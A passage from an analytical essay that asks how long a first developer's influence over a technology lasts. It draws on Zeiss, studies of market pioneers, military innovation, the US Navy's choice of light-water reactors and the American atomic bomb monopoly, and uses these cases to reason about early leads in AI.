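A first developer may also keep its influence by surviving as an organisation. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations take on features of the period when they are founded and keep them long after conditions have changed. Later researchers call this imprinting.

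The German optical firm Zeiss is one example. Carl Zeiss founded it in Jena in 1846 and insisted on very precise manufacturing. The physicist Ernst Abbe, who joined in 1866, developed a theory that let the firm design microscopes scientifically instead of by trial and error. In 1945 the US Army took 77 of its most important staff west before handing Jena over to the Soviets. They started a new firm in West Germany without the old patent documents and technical drawings, but they rebuilt much of the earlier organisation, including its emphasis on precision and science-based design.

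Researchers have studied Zeiss because so much of it persisted, so it is weak evidence of how common such persistence is. Stinchcombe's original claim also gives less support to the importance of identity than it may seem to, because if an organisation takes its features from the period in which it is founded, a rival founded in the same year would have had many of the same ones. Cases like Zeiss, in which the habits of particular people can be traced, are more relevant. But a firm can keep its founders' habits while losing its influence over the technology, and then the imprint affects only the firm.

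### How quickly influence fades

Most early influence is neither permanent nor brief, so it helps to put a rate on it. Suppose a first developer's influence keeps 80% of its strength each decade. After 50 years 0.8⁵ of it is left, or 33%, and after 100 years 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Small changes in the rate make a large difference:

| Kept per decade | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
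| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

If the first developer keeps 80% of its influence each decade, its total influence over time equals about 45 years at full strength. If it keeps 95%, the total is about 195 years. These rates are only illustrations, but two people who agree that a first developer matters at the start could easily disagree this much about the total.

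The percentages can also be read as the chance that an arrangement is still in place, if each decade brings a 20% risk that a war, a new law or a better product ends it. This is often more realistic, since the coal wagons didn't fade gradually and Stephenson's gauge has lost little ground in almost two centuries.

Any influence that shrinks at a constant rate, however slowly, eventually falls to almost nothing. It can be permanent only if the rate of loss falls to zero, and people who claim that a lead in AI could last forever worry that this could happen. In Arthur's model, the risk of losing the lead is high at first and disappears at the threshold, so a first developer's early record may be a poor guide to how long its influence will last.

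## How competition and imitation reduce a first developer's influence

In Arthur's model, adopters who end up with the worse technology get a lower payoff and nothing else happens to them. But real firms can go bankrupt and states can lose wars, which gives them a reason to abandon an early choice even when switching is expensive.

### Selection between rivals

Allan Dafoe bases his version of technological determinism on a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. A group can ignore a new technology or use it however it likes until another group uses it in a way that wins more battles or brings in more money. The first group eventually has to do the same or lose resources to the second. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe discussed the old argument against determinism that technology only opens a door, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".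 Over long periods, societies that started out with different technologies should therefore become more alike.

Competition can change behaviour without any fighting. Just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid learning from crashes, governments and firms change course because they expect to lose otherwise. This makes it harder to test the theory that competition drives their behaviour, and Dafoe concedes that someone could equally attribute it to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

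Dafoe's best case is Japan, where the pressure came suddenly from outside. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gunmaking under central control and kept the country largely closed. Gunsmiths went on making small numbers of firearms, so Dafoe goes too far when he says that Japan lost the technology, but the country did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and the new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry. The shoguns' choice had lasted for more than two centuries only because no stronger power had challenged it.

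Dafoe's other example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. The cost became too high during wartime, and Britain moved to a national grid. In the interview, Dafoe dated this to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the grid, so the First World War fits better.

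Rivals can also catch up by copying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. AI companies can copy by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation. Copying does not always weaken the first developer's influence, because it can spread the original design. When France gave up its own type of power reactor for an American one, for example, the American design spread even though France built and ran the reactors.

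### How much time it takes

Competition erases a first developer's influence on a feature of a technology only if rivals can take customers or territory from one another, the feature affects who wins, and the contest lasts long enough. The time needed depends heavily on the size of the rival's advantage. As a rough example, suppose 90% of users have the first developer's design and the rest have a rival design, whose number of users grows 5% faster each year. The ratio between them starts at 9 to 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1.05 a year, so the two are level after ln 9 / ln 1.05, or about 45 years. If the rival design grows 20% faster, it takes about 12 years. If it grows 1% faster, it takes about 221 years, which is longer than most technologies stay in use.

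Raising the first design's starting share from 90% to 99% of users only about doubles the time a better rival needs to catch up. If the rival's user base grows 5% a year relative to the first design's, the wait rises from 45 years to 94. This calculation assumes that the rival's advantage stays the same. With increasing returns, the first design may grow faster despite being worse, in which case it never loses its lead.

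### Where the pressure is weak

A monopolist can keep an inferior design because its customers cannot buy from anyone else. A law can also keep an inferior design in use, as it did with the British coal wagons. Geography protected Japan, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. He also doubted that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, designs its cities or sets its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still drives reform.

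Competition also has no effect on a feature if rivals do equally well with either option. ASCII, a 1960s code that computers use to store letters as numbers, assigns 65 to capital A. Another number would have worked about as well if everyone had used it, so no firm could win customers by changing it. Stephenson's track gauge is a similar case.

This suggests that a first developer will have the most lasting influence on features that cost users little. A safety rule that makes a product much more expensive is less likely to last unless a law or agreement also binds rivals. What survives competition is not necessarily good for people. Dafoe notes that the move to farming probably made the median person's health and welfare worse for a long time, but farming spread anyway.

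### How long market pioneers last

In surveys from the 1980s, being first looked very valuable for firms. Pioneers had an average market share of about 30%, and almost half were market leaders. Much of this evidence came from a database called PIMS, in which one person at each business said whether it had been a pioneer. The database left out firms that had failed, and 52% of the businesses in it classed themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

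Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, relied instead on what people had written at the time. They used 450 articles and 125 books to try to identify the first firm to sell each of 50 kinds of product. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as the pioneer of restaurant franchising. They could not identify the first seller of some older products, such as soap and flour, so the main results cover 36. The "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market first began to grow quickly, had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

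| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | almost half | 11% | 53% |
| Failed | not counted | 47% | 8% |

Counting failed pioneers accounts for about half of the gap in market share, since the pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%. Golder and Tellis think the rest arose mainly because the surveys mistook successful later entrants for pioneers. Among the 16 products that appeared after the Second World War, the median pioneer led its market for only five years. Pioneers of durable goods, such as dishwashers, failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for other goods. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

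The early leaders' record is somewhat inflated, because a firm only counts as an early leader if it has already done well. Golder and Tellis also picked the 36 products themselves, and the sample is small. However, they deliberately included products with long-standing leaders and famous pioneers, so a random sample might have made pioneers look worse. They measured market share, not profit, so some failed pioneers may have made good money first.

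Market leadership can last for decades. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, but many of them had not been first to market. Ivory soap, for example, went on sale in 1879, but Pears had been selling soap since 1789. This is consistent with Arthur's model, in which the first technology may not be the one that locks in.

These results are much stronger evidence about who controls a market than about whose design lasts. A pioneer's design can outlast its business, as Remington's keyboard outlasted the company's lead in typewriters. If a technology's design locks in early, a firm that fails within ten years may still have determined what everyone else makes.

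### When going first pays

Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) tried to explain why some first movers do better than others. According to UCLA Anderson Review, their survey of earlier research popularised the term "first-mover advantage" while demanding proof that such an advantage existed. They thought a first mover could gain from a technological lead protected by patents or experience, from taking scarce assets such as the best sites and suppliers, and from customers' switching costs.

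Bell's telephone business had the first of these, but Golder and Tellis point out that it dominated the market only after its settlement with Western Union, which required Bell to pay Western Union 20% of its revenue for 17 years.

Latecomers also have advantages, because they can use what the first mover spent money to learn and can wait until it is clear what customers want and which technology works. A new technology may give them another chance to enter the market, and the first mover may be slow to respond. Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company, was so good at following Sony that people called it *maneshita denki*, meaning "electronics that have been copied". *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998) adds that pioneers may build up the wrong skills and assets, because the best opportunities are not yet clear.

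*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* covers 36 product categories, with data on customers' tastes for 12 of them. Pioneers did better where customers cared more about variety and worse where they cared more about quality. They also had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited more from newer technology. The data on tastes cover few categories, but the results make sense because a rival can overtake a pioneer by making something better, and this is easier when the technology is improving quickly.

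### Which military inventions spread

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation among states depends mainly on how much it costs to adopt and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. When other states can adopt it quickly, being first brings little advantage.

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was committed to battleships and used carriers mainly to launch aircraft that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. As Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and made the carrier a mobile airfield. Carriers demanded so much that few other countries could do the same. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and most countries chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead.

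Britain had a similar problem after 1906, when it launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship far more powerful than earlier ones. It had a large old fleet to replace, while newer naval powers such as Germany did not. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, this difference helped Germany gain on Britain after initially lagging behind.

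Nuclear weapons required huge sums but little reorganisation of the armed forces, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. As knowledge spread and the cost fell, more states could build them. Technologies with commercial uses spread faster, because companies have their own reasons to adopt them. By the mid-nineteenth century, all of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia gained an edge by combining them effectively first, but other armies then reorganised to do the same.

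A first developer is most likely to keep a military lead if the technology is expensive, has no commercial use and suits the way its forces already work. Horowitz gives stealth aircraft as an example of a costly, complex and purely military technology. The organisational part of his theory is harder to check than the financial part. A government can estimate what a carrier costs, but it may not know whether its navy can change until the navy has tried. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about military culture risk circular reasoning for this reason.

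### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's rise over decades depends on how widely its firms adopt general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses across the economy and keep improving. This differs from the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. Ding thinks wide adoption depends largely on training enough ordinary engineers and agreeing on common standards.

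His case from the late nineteenth century is a good test, because Germany led in the most scientific new industry and the United States led in adoption. The British chemist William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. By then the United States had overtaken Britain in output per hour worked, while Germany had not. If leading such industries were decisive, Germany should have been the one to overtake Britain.

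Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which a large supply of mechanical engineers helped spread through many industries. Interchangeable parts came from France, as Heilbroner noted. Thomas Jefferson saw a French gunsmith demonstrate them in 1785 and wrote home about it. Britain bought American machines for its armoury at Enfield in the 1850s.

The main objection to Ding's argument is that the United States differed from Britain in many other ways. It had more land, coal and iron ore, a larger home market and more expensive labour, all of which encourage firms to use machinery and can raise output per worker. Britain might have fallen behind even with as many engineers as the United States. Ding's book has only three main historical cases, too few to separate these explanations, so his claim that engineering skills explain the American lead is uncertain.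 The evidence is stronger for his claim that inventing a technology is not enough, because France gained little from being first.

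## Nuclear reactors and the US Navy's choice of design

A reactor's moderator slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and its coolant carries the heat away to make steam. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. It needs enriched uranium, which has more than the natural 0.7% of uranium-235, the easily split form. Gas-graphite reactors, which have a graphite moderator and a gas coolant, can run on natural uranium, as can heavy-water reactors, which use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen.

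About nine-tenths of the world's nuclear generating capacity uses light water reactors. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that they are inferior to other types and became dominant largely because the US Navy had adopted them early for submarines.

The United States led in nuclear submarines, but other countries were first to supply nuclear electricity to the public. The Soviet Union opened a small plant at Obninsk in 1954, and Britain followed in October 1956 with Calder Hall, a gas-graphite station that also made plutonium for weapons. The first large American station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached full power in December 1957.

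### From submarines to power stations

In the early 1950s, nobody knew which type of reactor would produce the cheapest electricity. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of American studies that estimated the cost per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 mills (a mill is a tenth of a cent) for a boiling-water reactor, in which the coolant itself turns to steam, and 6.8 for a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its coolant liquid and makes steam in a separate loop. The estimates were 6.5 for fast breeders, which make more fuel than they use, and 10.3 for sodium-cooled graphite reactors. The summary's author warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

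The Navy wanted reactors for its submarines because a diesel engine needs air, which limits how long a submarine can stay underwater, and a reactor does not. According to Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the Navy's reactor programme, narrowed the options to two. Westinghouse developed a reactor cooled by pressurised water, and General Electric developed one cooled by liquid sodium. The prototype of the pressurised-water reactor for the submarine *Nautilus* first produced substantial power on 31 May 1953. The Navy also put a sodium reactor in the *Seawolf* but replaced it after a few years.

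Light water reactors moved from naval to civilian use partly because of a budget cut. In early 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier but was willing to reconsider if the project became civilian. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear work, objected that the design wasted scarce uranium-235 and that the reactor would be too small to matter economically. They also warned that building it for prestige might distort the technology's development, and Cowan argued roughly the same thing 37 years later. The commissioners gave Rickover the project anyway, on 16 June 1953.

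By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States. Light-water reactors therefore had experienced suppliers before most rival designs had a working plant.

### Subsidies, fixed prices and learning

American subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types that the United States had tested, which helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. In the United States, General Electric began selling complete power stations at a fixed price in 1963, and Westinghouse soon did the same. General Electric promised that the first, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, would produce electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year earlier.

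Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) count 14 such contracts in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy. Both companies lost heavily on them. Utilities then ordered another 44 plants in a year and a half without a fixed price and with very little evidence to go on. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. Cowan describes a loop in which American and European buyers were reassured by each other's orders.

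Cowan's argument is weakest on learning from experience. He cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by a further 4%. Yet Gillespie and colleagues report that American plants started in 1974–75 had an average real construction cost 440% higher than those started in 1966–67. Larger designs, new safety rules and construction delays may have hidden real gains from experience. But utilities had placed most of their orders before they could see any such gains, so confidence in light-water reactors probably entrenched them more than falling costs did.

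### What depended on the developer

The Navy's choice of design followed partly from its circumstances. A submarine needs a compact reactor, unlike a power station on land. The United States could also choose light water easily because it had already built uranium enrichment plants for its weapons programme. Another large navy with the same plants would have faced much the same choice.

Rickover's own influence is clearest in the programme's speed and in some engineering details. Cowan notes that Rickover settled on light water before studies of the alternatives were complete. Duncan gives a more precise example from Shippingport, where tests in 1954 had shown that the uranium alloy intended for much of the core might corrode badly in hot water. On 26 April 1955, Rickover switched to uranium dioxide, which is already oxidised, even though British engineers he telephoned had if anything strengthened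 the case for alloys. The civilian industry widely adopted uranium dioxide in zirconium-alloy tubes.

Rickover's reactor design and fuel spread more easily than his standards. At Shippingport he insisted on a government representative in the control room with the power to shut down the reactor, an arrangement that lasted about 25 years. The plant's training and operating procedures became models for the industry. But John McCone, who chaired the commission, toured Rickover's sites in 1958 and thought his methods were too elaborate and expensive for most companies to copy.

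Light water would probably have had a chance even without Rickover. The commission ran its first boiling-water experiment in 1953, the year of the *Nautilus* prototype, and Oyster Creek was a boiling-water plant. But General Electric had learned the reactor business partly on naval contracts, so boiling-water reactors also owed something to the Navy.

### Countries that started elsewhere

Canada had uranium but no enrichment plants, and it built on its wartime heavy-water research. All 17 of its operating reactors use heavy water, and India developed its own line from a Canadian design. This is good evidence that a country can keep a different reactor type for decades if it has the engineers and a utility willing to go on ordering it.

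Britain stayed with gas cooling for its second generation of reactors. In 1965 the government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, which used enriched uranium, over American light water. According to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025), eight of Britain's nine reactors are still of this type, and the ninth, at Sizewell, is a pressurised-water reactor. But no other country adopted the design, and the large stations that Britain is now building use pressurised water.

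France had stronger reasons to resist light water. Its gas-graphite reactors were a national achievement and ran on natural uranium, and Cowan notes that French officials hoped to spread them across Europe. But the state electricity company argued that light water would be cheaper, and the government abandoned gas-graphite in 1969. French industry then built Westinghouse designs under licence, and all 57 of France's operating reactors now use pressurised water. The French were judging light water partly by American orders placed after reactors had been sold at a loss, so their switch is weaker evidence of its merits than it looks.

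The Soviet Union is the closest comparison to the American case without Rickover. It had enrichment plants, wanted nuclear submarines, and used a pressurised-water reactor in its first one. Its civilian pressurised-water reactors, called VVERs, followed in the 1960s. Soviet engineers knew that the *Nautilus* worked, so their choice was not independent. But they could have relied solely on their other type of reactor, the RBMK, which used a graphite moderator and water coolant. After the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, an RBMK plant, they began building no new ones. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* now lists a new VVER alongside the old RBMKs at Kursk.

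A Soviet head start would therefore probably have left the world with light-water reactors too. A British, French or Canadian head start might have led to a different design, if that country had been able to pay for a similar rush of orders. Those three countries differed from the United States mainly in their access to enriched uranium and the size of their budgets, and much less in what they wanted from nuclear power.

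The table combines counts by reactor type from two International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sources. *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* covers 417 operating reactors, and *Under Construction Reactors* covers 62 as of 9 December 2025.

| Type | Operating | Share of operating capacity | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water (pressurised or boiling) | 350 | 90% | 57 |
| Heavy water | 46 | 6% | 1 |
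| Graphite moderator, water coolant | 10 | 2% | 0 |
| Graphite moderator, gas coolant | 8 | 1% | 0 |
| Fast breeder | 2 | 0.4% | 4 |
| High-temperature gas | 1 | less than 0.1% | 0 |

At the end of 2025, light-water reactors made up 84% of operating reactors and 92% of those under construction, so their lead was still growing.

### Whether light water was simply good enough

Gillespie and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than Cowan's. From 1955 the commission helped utilities build demonstration plants of many types, and light water was the most economical and reliable. A sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, suffered equipment failures, and the commission gave up on the type in 1964. An organic-cooled plant at Piqua, Ohio, started two years late. Heavy-water projects ran into delays, and the Fermi fast breeder near Detroit partly melted down in 1966. Pathfinder, an ambitious light-water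 plant designed to heat its steam further inside the reactor, also failed and never entered commercial operation.

These trials do not distinguish between the two explanations, because light water had already received years of naval funding when it entered them. Of the 16 American prototypes in operation, under construction or planned at the end of 1961, 11 used light water. Rival designs were at the stage the Navy's engineers had reached a decade earlier, and the commission often dropped a design after one plant failed. However, the Navy had also funded sodium-cooled reactors and still chose water for its submarines.

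Cowan's evidence that light water was inferior is also limited. He reports that heavy-water reactors had the better operating record up to 1987, and that Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had become very reliable by the mid-1980s. Light water looked much better when he compared countries instead of individual reactors, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran theirs so well. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Nobody can observe that benefit for the alternatives, since no country has built them on anything like the same scale.

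The evidence supports Cowan's claim that light water's early lead lasted better than his claim that it was an inferior technology. The Navy's choice probably gave light water a lead that its rivals could not close by the 1960s, but the world may have lost little by it. The argument that it did lose is mostly about safety. Light-water reactors can overheat if they lose their coolant, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Other coolants have their own dangers. Sodium, for example, reacts strongly with water.

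### Keeping the alternatives out

Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission later narrowed its research. Milton Shaw, who had led Rickover's team at Shippingport, took over the commission's reactor division in 1964. From about 1968 he put the division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder reactor and ended the national laboratories' work on other designs, along with much of their safety research on light-water reactors. The breeder he wanted at Clinch River, Tennessee, was never built.

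Rofer, who worked at Los Alamos when its reactor division closed, argues that Shaw's decision shaped today's industry more than any other since the wartime bomb project. That seems too strong, at least for the choice of coolant, because utilities had already ordered dozens of light-water plants by 1968. His decision mattered more in the decades that followed, when a company that wanted to build another kind of reactor had little recent research to draw on.

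Licensing was a further obstacle to other designs. The general design criteria that American regulators issued in 1971 set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. The 1974 rule on emergency cooling covers light-water reactors with uranium oxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes, the fuel that Rickover had picked for Shippingport. A company with a different design must work out with the regulator which rules apply and what should replace the others. Regulators would presumably have written their rules around whichever type dominated, so the rules preserved the early choice but did not cause it. In 2019 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, to write rules for any kind of reactor.

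Several projects now test how far the Navy's choice can be reversed. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium in Wyoming. The project's main contractor withdrew in September 2026, but TerraPower still planned to start operating the reactor in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). Natrium also entered Britain's design assessment in June (World Nuclear News, 2026, *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process*).

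Another American company, X-energy, plans to supply a Dow chemical plant with electricity and heat from gas-cooled reactors (Canary Media, *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*). Its permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, and the NRC (2026) counted it as the third for an advanced reactor that year. India's 500-megawatt sodium-cooled breeder achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the Japanese nuclear industry association JAIF (2026). China began building a 600-megawatt gas-cooled plant on 6 November.

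Licensing rules and seventy years of experience with light water have therefore not stopped work on other reactor designs. But each of these projects depends on a government or a very rich backer willing to pay for an unproven design, as the Navy once did for light water. They also tend to offer something that light-water plants do not, such as hotter steam for industry or a way to breed fuel. None has yet shown that it can sell electricity more cheaply than those plants.

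Companies developing a new kind of small reactor often still choose light water. Canada, after more than half a century of using heavy-water reactors, began building a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor at Darlington in June 2026. In September, American regulators approved construction of the same model at Clinch River (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026), the planned site of Shaw's breeder reactor.

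## The atomic bomb and the four-year American monopoly

The United States had enrichment plants ready for its power reactors because it had built the plants during the Second World War to make an atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who made the bomb did so because they feared that Nazi Germany might make one first. That danger turned out to be small. The American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

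### A race against Germany

In 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. A British committee confirmed in July 1941 that 25 pounds would be enough. Winston Churchill approved a British bomb because of this finding, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018). Roosevelt heard about the finding in October 1941 and told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to go ahead. Britain soon ran short of resources and sent its scientists to join the American effort, the Manhattan Project.

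The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had made a similar calculation, starting from the same published paper by Peierls, and put the figure at 10 kilograms before the German invasion of June 1941 interrupted them. Governments responded very differently to this shared knowledge. The United States and Britain decided to build a bomb, the Soviet Union set up a small research project in 1942, and Germany in effect decided against it. Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people in total worked on the German project. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg misjudged how much uranium a bomb needs or did not much want to build one.

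By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers following the armies into Europe had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, then left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, and is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test.

### Szilard and the Franck Report

After Germany surrendered, some of the scientists tried to change the government's plans for the bomb. Szilard took his concerns to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, finished a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), named after the committee's chairman, said that fear of a German bomb had been the "compelling reason" for working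 so fast. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control the weapon, and proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The Franck Report also argued that if no international agreement was possible, the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". In that case, the United States should reveal the bomb as late as it could, so that rivals had to work from guesses while its lead grew. The report expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

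The decision to use the bomb on Japan was largely made by the time of the Franck Report. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson and his advisers, including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the scientists' case unpersuasive (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Military censors later inked out parts of the scientists' report.

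This looks like a clear case of developer drift, a change over time in the first developer's aims. The scientists had wanted protection against a German bomb, but the government used the weapon to end the war with Japan, which had no bomb. Officials may have changed their minds less than the scientists supposed, however, since Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The scientists had great influence while the government needed them to say whether a bomb would work, but little once it was close to having one.

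### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Moscow

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August killed at least 100,000 people, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The Soviet Union had attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria between the two bombings, and historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to bring about the surrender. Their effects are hard to separate because, by Holloway's account, after Hiroshima Stalin brought the attack forward by 48 hours, fearing that the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him.

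America's position explains the bombing better than its values do, since it was at war with an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A wartime agreement required the consent of Britain, the country most likely to have built the bomb if the United States had not, and Britain gave it.

After the war, Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Moscow more accommodating. Stalin decided the best answer was to show no fear, and told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, describes how Byrnes turned to negotiation at the end of 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin while only the United States had the bomb.

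The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, though it had more than 100 by 1949. American generals such as Curtis LeMay wanted to attack before the Soviets had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that it held back partly because the public was tired of war and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in reply. Some officials also thought that starting a war was against American principles, so values may have played a part. But the small stockpile and the Soviet army would have constrained a less scrupulous government too.

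The best argument for the monopoly's value is that it may have protected Western Europe after most American soldiers had gone home. But Holloway thinks Stalin did not want another war soon, in which case there was less to deter than Americans believed.

### The offer to give up the bomb

The United States took the unusual step of offering to end its own monopoly. A State Department report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer did much to shape, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would spread these plants among countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system broke down.

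President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal at the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans could therefore have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn, having given up almost nothing.

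Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. The Soviets objected that the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the stages of Baruch's plan, and that the authority would answer to a United Nations in which America's friends had a majority. They also objected that inspectors would learn where to aim a preventive attack.

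The Soviet position shifted a little. Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals. One of the delegation's scientists had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking at all. Holloway doubts that Stalin wanted an agreement, since Stalin had already ordered the building of a Soviet bomb and mainly wished to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

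Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials were counting on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. Baruch's ego shaped the terms, because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report, but better terms would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think it might have taken much larger changes to rescue international control, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. They admit that historians know far less about the Soviet side. Still, Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

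It is hard to imagine Stalin making a similar offer had the Soviet Union built the bomb first, so the two possible first developers did differ in this respect. But the difference had little effect on what followed, because a country with a monopoly cannot share control with a rival that does not trust it.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while the UN talks were under way. It moved the bomb programme from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The act also made information about designing weapons or producing their materials secret from the moment anyone created it, and barred the government from sharing it with other countries.

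The American ban on sharing nuclear weapons information applied even to Britain. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Congress did not allow close cooperation again until 1958. The ban therefore lost the United States some goodwill without preventing a second Western arsenal.

Civilian control is the part of the scientists' programme that lasted. They campaigned hard against a rival bill that the military favoured, and a civilian department still makes American warheads. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that the campaign took the scientists' time and energy away from international control when they might have improved the American proposal.

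### How much the spies helped

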